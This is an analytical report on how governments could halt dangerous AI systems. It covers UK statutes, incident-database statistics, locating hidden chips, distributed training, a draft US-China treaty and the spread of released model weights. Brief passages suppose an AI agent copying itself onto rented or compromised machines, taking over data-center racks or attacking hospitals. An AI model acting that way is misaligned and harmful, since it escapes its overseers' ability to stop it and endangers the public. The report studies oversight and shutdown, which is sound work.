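The UK's Communications Act 2003 lets the Secretary of State require the regulator Ofcom to suspend or restrict a network provider's right to operate. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary for national security or to protect the public from a threat to safety or health. Unlike the wire powers in section 706 of the American Communications Act, this power does not require a war or the threat of one. It could help disconnect a data center from outside networks, but it could not stop the computers inside.

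The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, ministers can make temporary regulations that prohibit activities or take control of property. In principle, they could apply these regulations to a developer, a cloud company, a data-center operator and an electricity supplier at once. Ministers can act when an emergency is imminent, but they must show that existing laws would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and after seven days if Parliament does not approve them. No government has used this power, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so ministers would probably hesitate to use it against one company's model.

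The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give the government a more specific power over data centers. The version introduced in November 2025 would regulate data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. The Secretary of State could direct an operator to take necessary and proportionate steps if a compromise of its systems, or the threat of one, endangered national security.

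The bill is meant to protect data centers from attack, so it is an uncertain basis for halting an AI system. If an agent had taken over part of a data center, a direction to isolate the affected racks would fit the bill's purpose. But if a paying tenant were running a dangerous agent and the building's equipment worked normally, the operator could argue that nobody had compromised its systems. The 30-megawatt building in the earlier example would at least be large enough for the bill to cover.

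### How rare binding halt powers are

Perez found a binding requirement to stop, or to be able to stop, in only seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed. They are the EU's AI Act, the two Korean laws, Vietnam's law, the two sets of Chinese measures, and California's AI Transparency Act. The California law requires a company to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. Only the EU's AI Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. None of the forty covers the servers, chips or power supply that an AI system runs on.

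The figure of seven in forty makes such requirements look rarer than they are. Nine of the forty are technical standards or company frameworks, which seldom bind anyone. Another thirteen are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem. Without these two groups, the count is seven of eighteen. The finding about servers, chips and power holds either way, but it covers only laws and policies written for AI. Britain's communications and emergency laws could apply to some of that infrastructure, as could the American powers over networks and electricity, though governments have not tried them on an AI system.

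### What the incident record shows

Perez analyzed reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog run by a nonprofit, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop his method and excluded 187 of the rest because AI was only incidental to them, which left 1,213.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident separately under the same written instructions. They recorded what stopped the system, if anything did. They also judged whether anyone could have stopped it and, if the means were missing, whether the gap was technical or legal. Perez settled disagreements under rules he had set in advance and decided some of the hardest cases himself.

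In 972 of the incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 were halted in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the developer or another private organization | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Officials and judges together account for 99 of the 241 halts (41%), more than the companies that made or used the systems. Platforms and cloud providers account for 14%, although they can often act without the developer's help.

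In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and the technology in 126. For agentic systems the pattern was reversed, with 5 legal gaps and 30 technical ones. A new legal power might therefore help considerably with harmful content or unfair automated decisions, but an official who orders an agent stopped may find that nobody has built the means to do it.

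These results are less certain than their exact numbers make them look. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. On a standard measure that corrects for this, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.32 for feasibility. They could also agree on a wrong answer. When Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five of the answers.

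The finding that the gap was usually a lack of authority depends heavily on one rule. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread on online platforms as a legal gap, because victims mainly lacked a right to have it removed. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, on the ground that no tool can reliably screen out such content, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez acknowledges that a reader could reasonably classify many of these cases differently.

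The true share of dangerous systems that somebody stops is probably higher than 20%, because the database is a collection of failures. If an engineer shuts down a misbehaving system before it hurts anyone, journalists often have nothing to report. Perez also did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, even if the withdrawal kept the harm from happening again.

The reversal for agentic systems rests on just 35 incidents, and Perez had not planned that comparison. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. In many of the vehicle and robot cases, the missing technology was something like a sensor that could recognize a truck or a child in time, which has little to do with revoking an agent's credentials or shutting down its server. The data end in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

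## Computing power that is hidden or outside the order's territory

An interim halt can fail even if it binds every company it names, because the activity may continue on machines that the authority cannot find or has no power over. This problem matters most for orders to stop training. Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips and as much electricity as a town, so an authority has a realistic chance of finding the sites where training could happen, but not those where inference could.

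### Monitored chips, new chips and hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) examines how governments could enforce an international agreement that limits AI training. It starts from the principle that any group of chips powerful enough to break the agreement must be under a "control regime", in which somebody monitors the chips and can stop them. Governments would have to keep monitored chips compliant, bring newly made chips into the regime, and find hidden chips.

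Inspectors would work inside the data centers to keep monitored chips compliant. They would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. If they were still unsure, they could shut down the whole building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even if dangerous training runs become much smaller, because inspectors would already be monitoring every chip. But they take this regime largely from an earlier treaty draft and leave legal and commercial obstacles aside. A shutdown is also harder than they suggest if the operator resists and has enough diesel on site to run for two days.

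New chips are fairly easy to control because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, and governments could stop production if tracking failed. China's own chip industry is the main complication. Controlling new chips matters less for an interim halt than for a long agreement, because few would arrive during a halt of several weeks.

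Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They found that the eight proposals they compared focused more on supervising known chips than on finding unknown ones.

### Where the chips are

The best public figures come from the research group Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, by Epoch's count, the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them (78%) to the company that owns them, and it attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the companies. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

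Epoch has matched far fewer chips to a building. The facilities in its catalog hold about 15% of the total, or roughly 3 million. Epoch looked only for very large sites and relied on permits, company documents, satellite images and other public sources. Governments could locate more chips by searching more widely, and they could also ask the known owners and penalize those who lied.

The ownership figures also have gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals and credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the developer using them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The missing chips could just as well be scattered among thousands of small buyers, so the number is not evidence that such a cluster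 exists.

### How small a facility searchers can find

Most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents should be possible to find if nobody is trying to hide them. A site that large draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building its size, even in satellite images. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings.

Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power too.

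The figure of 10,000 is based on a single study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested software for recognizing data centers. It identified every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore gives little evidence of where between 3 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a greater effort might find smaller facilities and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

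Deliberately hiding a data center allows a larger one to escape detection, but how much larger is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more optimistic. It argues that governments could probably find every relevant data center as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips.

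Whether a hidden site matters depends on what it could do before the halt ends. The table shows how long a site would take to reach the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in a treaty draft discussed below, assuming its chips run at 40% of their top speed.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
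|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years |

A site with 1,000 H100s, well below the detection floor, could complete only about a tenth of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run during a 30-day halt. But the same site could exceed the treaty draft's lower limit in a month, so enforcing a lower limit requires a much better search for hidden sites.

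An authority also has no time to start searching once it has issued an interim halt, so it needs a register of data centers beforehand. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think governments could locate the large data centers in days or weeks, but smaller ones would take longer. A developer cannot set up a hidden site in response to an order, because the chips, power and staff would have to be in place already. Governments and developers with government backing are much more likely to have prepared one than a company whose investors and auditors expect to see what it bought.

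### Why the floor matters more each year

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical average of a threefold reduction each year. Chips also do more work with the same electricity, about 1.6 times as much each year according to Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, who put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. If both trends continue, the facility needed to reproduce a model that now takes 100,000 H100s shrinks quickly:

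| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Power with the chips of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 130 megawatts |
| 1 | 33,000 | 27 megawatts |
| 2 | 11,000 | 6 megawatts |
| 3 | 3,700 | 1 megawatt |

The facility would fall below 10 megawatts after about 20 months but would still hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Searchers look for heat and power use, and more efficient chips produce less heat and use less power for the same computing capacity. The smallest capacity searchers can detect, measured in H100-equivalents, therefore rises as chips become more efficient, even if search methods stay the same.

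Progress may not be this smooth. Scher and colleagues point to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. The table also shows how easily someone could repeat an old achievement, but developers usually use the savings to train larger models, so the newest training runs may stay visible for years. A halt on the most advanced training will remain enforceable for longer than a halt on everything above a fixed level of danger.

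Spreading training over distant sites could make each facility even smaller. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, ordinary large-scale training requires very fast connections in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of machines under one owner. A developer that can train without these no longer needs a single large building.

Researchers have removed some of these requirements, at least for small models, usually by having sites exchange results less often, as INTELLECT-1 did. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) goes further by having each machine update only part of the model, which reduces both memory use and communication. A two-billion-parameter model trained this way on 16 separate graphics chips connected over the internet performed about as well as centrally trained models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026)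 describes a public run with 7.5 billion parameters in which different machines handled different layers of the model, and suggests that the field may be further along than many researchers realize.

These models are still far smaller than those a government would likely halt. INTELLECT-1 took roughly 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than 1% of the EU threshold. The results show that distance no longer prevents training, but training a leading developer's next model this way might still be much slower.

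*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists this trend among the main difficulties in searching for undeclared data centers. Dividing a run does increase the risk of discovery, because each additional site has its own staff, suppliers and neighbors. If searchers had a 10% chance of finding each of ten sites independently, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. But the run might continue at the remaining sites, so the discovery would do more to help investigators than to enforce the halt.

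### What a state can demand abroad

An authority may know exactly where the chips are but have no jurisdiction over the building that houses them. It can then try to enforce the order against the company that owns the chips.

| Owner of the chips | Location | Whom the authority can order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic company | At home | The owner, the data-center operator and their suppliers | They may refuse or delay |
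| Domestic company | Abroad | The owner's headquarters | The host country may object |
| Foreign company | At home | The local operator and suppliers | The owner can continue elsewhere |
| Foreign company | Abroad | Nobody directly | The authority needs another government's help |

The United States can control an unusual amount of computing power abroad through its own companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Many of their data centers are in other countries, but headquarters can usually switch off those servers remotely, so an order to five companies could in principle stop most of the world's AI chips. The June order also took effect abroad, on a smaller scale, when it took the two Claude models offline in every region.

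Halting computers abroad is harder legally than technically. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise. Microsoft relied on this presumption when it refused to comply with a 2013 US warrant for emails stored in Dublin. An appeals court sided with the company in 2016, but in 2018 Congress required American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. That statute covers handing over data, not stopping computers, so Congress would need to include similar language about foreign reach in a law on AI halts.

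The host country can also resist the order. Since 1996, an EU regulation has forbidden European companies, including the European subsidiaries of American ones, to comply with certain US sanctions. A government that saw an American halt as an attack on its industry could pass a similar rule. A local court might also order the provider to restore service, a risk Microsoft faced when it cut off Nayara Energy in India.

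The European Union is in the opposite position, because none of the five largest owners of AI chips is European. Even if EU law allowed it to stop an American-owned data center in Ireland, the owner could move the work to the United States.

### When the work moves to a country outside the halt

An order that binds a company still applies when the company moves its work abroad. If an American developer resumed a halted training run in a country that had not joined the halt, American courts could still reach its managers, bank accounts and most of its staff. Enforcement becomes difficult when somebody else continues the work, such as a foreign competitor, or a new firm that hires the developer's researchers and has no assets in the United States.

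Computing power that is hidden or outside the order's territory hardly matters in a halt of a few weeks. The June halt ended after eighteen days, and a new firm would probably need longer to obtain 10,000 chips. In a longer halt, competitors could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would draw level in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would need a couple of years if both countries paused.

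The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team (Scher et al.) describes other ways outsiders could weaken a long halt. Member states might secretly move their research to countries where nobody monitors it. A few experienced researchers who emigrated could greatly strengthen a small foreign program. Companies outside the halt could undercut those inside it, which would give hesitant governments a reason to stay out.

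### A draft agreement between states

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty to deal with these problems. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They want to prevent its development until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. The treaty is therefore mainly a long-term prohibition, but it also provides for interim halts.

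The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would supervise training. Members would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. If monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behavior, the technical body could pause a run, or a class of runs, until it judged them safe to continue.

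This would be an interim halt on suspicion alone, which the EU's rules do not allow. But each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions. China or the United States could therefore stop a rival's training run from starting, though neither could be sure of pausing one already under way, because the country hosting the run could veto the pause. The developer's own government would also have to make the developer obey.

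Scher and colleagues would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Chips in separate places would count as one group if they were working together, which is meant to cover distributed training. They concede that groups of fewer than 100 chips, including many above the threshold, may be quite difficult to find, so they would supplement satellites with sales records, interviews and whistleblower protections.

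If a member suspected a secret site, the Council could call an inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the Council would have to agree unanimously, so either founding member could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would have to use the refusal and its own spying to judge whether the site existed.

The coalition would rely first on its control of the chip supply to constrain countries that stayed outside. Members would normally refuse to sell those countries AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Outsiders could still rent chips inside the coalition, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Members would also have to stop their people and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise assisting prohibited research anywhere. If a company in one member state hired someone in another to operate chips in a third, all three governments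 would be responsible for stopping it.

As a last resort, the draft treaty would let a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence sabotage the project electronically, seize the chips or bomb the data center. Other members would agree not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty would have made no such promise. This provision is unsuitable for an interim halt because a mistaken airstrike could start a war, which is far worse than the financial loss from a mistaken order to a cloud company.

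### Dean Ball's objections and the replies

In March 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball set out the difficulties of an American-Chinese AI pause in five questions. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reprinted them. Ball was then at the Foundation for American Innovation and has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

Ball asks what condition would end the pause, who would decide whether it had been met, and what would happen if the two countries disagreed. He also asks whether Washington would need to stop Americans from investing in chip factories and laboratories elsewhere and revoke researchers' passports to keep them from leaving. He notes that both measures are common in autocracies. Finally, he asks whether the agreement would therefore have to include every country able to host large data centers.

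Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks opponents who keep attacking a unilateral American pause when supporters of a pause are proposing a mutual one. The complaint is fair about much of the debate, but it does not apply to Ball, who starts by assuming a mutual agreement.

The MIRI team's post doesn't mention Ball, but in it the team answers much of the objection about other countries. The team argues that the coalition does not need every country, because outsiders without advanced chips could not train leading models in a reasonable time. The coalition would attract new members by offering access to its computers, and penalize holdouts with sanctions and bans on importing their AI services. This argument is persuasive while the chip supply stays concentrated, but less so as dangerous training becomes possible in smaller facilities. The team also warns that delay makes the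 problem harder.

Scher and colleagues concede more than they refute of Ball's criticism about money and people. They would not revoke passports, but they would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from traveling to certain countries, and those researchers could be arrested for dangerous work done abroad. They would also pay former AI developers to do safer research. Their ban on funding prohibited research is also a capital control, though narrower than Ball describes. They reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research, and that leaving superintelligence to a handful of company leaders would threaten freedom more.

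They only partly explain how the pause would end. They suggest conditions such as a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but they leave the details to negotiators. The Council decides by consensus, so the restrictions would stay in place if its members disagreed, which may tempt a dissatisfied country to withdraw.

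Most of Ball's questions matter much less if the halt lasts only three weeks, because nobody needs to control investment or emigration during so short a halt. His question about how the halt would end applies just as much to a short one, as Anthropic found in June when it could not learn what would satisfy the government. Two governments would have even more trouble improvising an answer than one government and one company did.

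### What the United States and China have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue of their current talks in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 25, during President Xi's state visit, the White House announced a continuing dialogue that would next meet by November. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence," so Berkowitz's title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over the kind of system that Scher and colleagues fear.

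The dialogue is for the US and China to "exchange views on risks and benefits". They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments. They promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026).

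After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US government said they both believed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

None of these commitments requires either country to limit training, count chips, admit inspectors or halt anything at the other's request. It may be too early to expect more. Brookings recommends that such talks begin with regular exchanges of information and research on risk, and take up red lines only after the two sides have built some trust.

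The incident channel could still help with an interim halt. If an AI agent attacked American hospitals from servers in China, American officials could use the channel to tell Chinese officials which servers to look at. Chinese officials could then decide whether to shut them down under China's own laws.

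## Model weights that have been released or copied

An authority has to know which servers to name before it can ask another government for help. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody has a complete list of the servers running it. The developer can close its own service, but it cannot shut down anyone else's copy. A halt therefore stops the model everywhere only if every company and person with a copy carries it out.

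### How copies leave the developer

Copies at licensed hosts are the easiest to halt. The developer has a contract with each host, so it can give the authority a full list of hosts or pass the order on to them itself, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

After an open release, the developer doesn't know who has the weights. A download site may have a record of which accounts downloaded the file, but those users can copy it for others, and open licenses generally allow this. Most holders are ordinary companies, universities and hobbyists. Many of them would obey a binding order if they were told about it and it was valid in their country.

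A thief has already broken the law and will not come forward. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights and keeps them to itself, there is only one new holder, but no court can enforce an order against it. If the thief posts the weights online, thousands of people may soon have copies. Such a leak resembles an open release, except that nobody has a license to use the weights, which discourages companies with a reputation to protect from using them.

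An AI agent could also place copies of itself on machines it has rented or broken into. The machine's owner then becomes the executing party without knowing it, and investigators have to look for side effects such as an unexplained transfer of a very large file. If the agent copies only its own program and still depends on a closed model, the developer can stop every copy by refusing its requests, but an agent that also has the weights can run without the developer.

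### One server is enough

A trillion parameters (the numbers in a weights file) take up about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, if each is stored in 8 bits, or one byte. A server with eight AI chips of 192 gigabytes each has 1,536 gigabytes of fast memory, so it can hold the whole model and still have about 500 gigabytes for the data the model uses while running.

Developers often store parameters at 4 bits, which halves the space. The table compares the trillion-parameter example with two open models from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. The hardware details for Kimi K2.6 come from *Kimi K2.6*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Most of those for Kimi K3 come from vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

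| Model | Memory needed | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1,000 gigabytes, plus working space | Eight 192-gigabyte chips |
| Kimi K2.6, one trillion parameters at 4 bits | About 640 gigabytes in all | Eight H200s or four B300s |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters, mostly at 4 bits | 1,561 gigabytes, plus working space | Eight B300s, sixteen B200s or thirty-two H100s |

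K3's files take up about 1,560 gigabytes, which the cloud company Spheron calculates is 25 gigabytes too large for eight 192-gigabyte chips. Another cloud company, Hyperstack, got K3 running on 32 rented H100s, older chips that vLLM's launch guide does not recommend for it. The rent was $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month.

Searchers may fail to find a data center with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Hyperstack's K3 setup uses 32 chips, 0.3% of that number, so a data center just below that size could run about 300 copies of K3. A single server with eight B300s draws roughly 15 kilowatts, while a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. Every K3 setup in the table exceeds the 16-H100 threshold in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, but they concede that inspectors might not find setups this small.

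This hardware is still far beyond a household. 凤凰网's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) works out that K3's files alone would fill the memory of 25 Mac minis, which would exchange data too slowly to be much use. It also reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips, and concludes that the practical users are cloud companies, specialized hosts and large businesses. But a small number of chips is enough for a criminal group or an agent, because neither has to serve millions of customers.

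### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap between open and closed models

Moonshot published the weights of its newest large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) also reports that Huawei has announced support for running the model on its own chips. Controls built into American chips would therefore not stop every copy, even if every American chip had them.

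Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. K3.1 Pro does less well in a ranking drawn from more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave agents real work. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it ranked first among open models but thirteenth overall.

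Broader measures put open models a few months behind. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's autumn survey found a lag of two to five months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's average of about four months and gives its own estimate of 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete.

A halt on one closed model can keep its abilities out of circulation for only a few months, unless somebody also halts the open developers. By early September, less than three months after the June order, the best open model was within two points of Fable 5 on a general index that Mozilla cites. The index does not measure hacking ability specifically, so an open model could match Fable's overall score and still be worse at hacking.

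The number of people who hold a given model is hard to count. About 3,700 developers were waiting to download K3 half an hour before its weights appeared on July 27, according to *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* (李, 2026). GLM-5.3, another leading Chinese open model, had 410,100 downloads about a week after its release in September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads in six months for its Qwen family of over 460 models.

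These figures greatly overstate the number of holders. One company's automated systems may download the same file thousands of times, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls downloads a very noisy metric. Models with more than 100 billion parameters have received only 1% of Hugging Face's downloads among models of known size, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*. However, a single download can lead to many copies that no website counts.

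People also modify the weights and publish the results. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with another 180 to 210 appearing each day. The autumn survey counted more than 170,000. Alibaba's figure in August was over 300,000, perhaps because it includes other sites. An order that named only the original Qwen files would not cover these derived models.

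### When 500 holders each have to obey

Suppose an authority finds 500 holders of a dangerous model and orders each of them to stop. If each obeys with probability 0.99, whatever the others do, the probability that all of them obey is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.66%.

| Holders | Probability that all obey | Average number that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5 |
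| 500 | 0.7% | 5 |
| 5,000 | Practically zero | 50 |

For an even chance that all 500 holders obey, each would have to be 99.86% likely to obey. Real holders do not decide independently, because they follow the news, consult the same law firms and respond to the same governments. Refusals would therefore probably come in clusters, such as every holder in a country that rejects the order. Clustering makes complete obedience somewhat more likely than the table suggests, but it also makes large-scale refusal more likely. The calculation also leaves out holders the authority never finds.

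The same order can still greatly reduce use. Suppose ten large hosts account for 90% of the model's use and 490 smaller holders account for the other 10%. If the ten hosts and the smaller holders responsible for half of the remaining use obey, total use falls by 95%.

Whether that is enough depends on the danger. If a model often gives harmful medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who ask, so cutting use by 95% prevents most of it. If the model can help somebody build a biological weapon, even one remaining user may be an unacceptable risk. The people the authority fears most are also likely to ignore the order, since they have the strongest reason to keep their copies.

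### Why publication weakens legal powers

US export rules do not cover technology or software that is publicly available without restrictions on sharing it. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have invoked this exclusion for Fable. The exclusion fits open weights much better, because Anthropic never released Fable's weights to the public. The Commerce Department could not use a letter like the one in June to require a license for a file that anyone can download. It could still forbid Americans from helping a foreign military intelligence agency use the file, because a separate rule covers such help even when the technology is public.

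In 2013, the US government tried to use export controls on files that were already public. Defense Distributed, a Texas group, had posted plans for a 3D-printable pistol. After two days and about 100,000 downloads, the State Department told the group to take the plans down. The group complied, but copies remained on file-sharing sites. Although the department acted quickly for a government agency, it was too late to limit who had the plans.

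The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has a similar gap, because its exemption for "informational materials" may protect published weights. Treasury rules limit the exemption to material that already exists. It may therefore fit published weights better than access to a hosted model, whose answers don't exist until a customer asks for them. No court has decided whether weights, which are a file of numbers that works like a machine, count as informational material.

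In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so China could not use the controls to recall Kimi K3 from foreign users. Open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, which might give officials a chance to examine a model before its release.

A recall request under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act would go only to the provider, and the text published by the European Commission does not mention copies that others have downloaded. The Act defines a recall of AI systems as getting them returned, taken out of service or disabled, but has no definition for general-purpose models. Moonshot could remove its files, warn the users it knows about and stop offering the model in Europe. It could not delete copies from other people's servers in the EU, and the Commission would have difficulty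 fining it for that.

The Commission could turn to companies that have modified the model, but few of them are likely to count as providers. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company normally becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original model, and most modifications use far less.

### Interim orders after a secret is out

Courts have faced this problem with books and magazines. In March 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The order held for six months. On September 16, a local newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case the next day. The magazine then published the article.

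British courts kept interim injunctions in force for more than a year after the information they protected had been published abroad. The government obtained the injunctions in 1986 to stop two newspapers from reporting allegations by Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer. Wright's memoir, *Spycatcher*, went on sale in the United States in July 1987, and British travelers could bring copies home. Later that month, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still voted three to two to keep the injunctions. In October 1988 it refused to make them permanent because publication abroad had destroyed the secrecy they were meant to protect. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the original injunctions but ruled that keeping them after July 1987 had violated freedom of expression.

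A California appeals court applied similar reasoning to software in 2004. It overturned a preliminary injunction against a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, because so many other sites had copied the program that it was probably no longer a trade secret. A developer whose weights leaked could face the same difficulty if it sued everyone who reposted them.

These cases suggest that an interim order against publishing weights is most useful before the first public copy appears. They weigh less against an order that bars people from running the model. Readers who had finished *Spycatcher* already knew its secrets, so another newspaper article could do little more damage. But a dangerous model can do new damage every time somebody runs it, so an order that closes down a large host still helps even if the file is on a thousand other machines.

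### LLaMA and DeepSeek

A developer has little control over model weights after they leak, as Meta learned in 2023. On February 24, it announced LLaMA, a group of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers for noncommercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that helped people get the weights, but the files continued to circulate.

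A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. A few days later, researchers at Stanford, who had obtained the weights from Meta, announced that they had spent less than $600 training the same model to follow instructions. They soon took down their public demonstration because of its cost and its tendency to produce false or harmful text. Their training data and code stayed online, and other people used them to make their own versions of the model.

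The license had more effect than the takedown notices. Companies that wanted to sell products could not safely build on the leaked weights, so other groups trained replacements, such as OpenLLaMA, that businesses could use legally. In July, Meta released Llama 2 under a license that allowed most commercial use. The original license had therefore reduced commercial use of the leaked models for a few months, but it had not prevented private use.

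Italy's order against DeepSeek two years later shows that a halt can stop a developer's service but leave its model available. The Chinese company published the weights of its R1 model on January 20, 2025. On January 28, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

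By then Microsoft and Amazon had both added R1 to their cloud services. An Italian business could use the model there, or download it and run it without sending any data to China. The authority was trying to protect personal data and did not object to the model itself, so this did not defeat its purpose. But if R1 had been dangerous, an order against DeepSeek would have removed the best-known way to use it and left the others open.

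### Measures that still work after release

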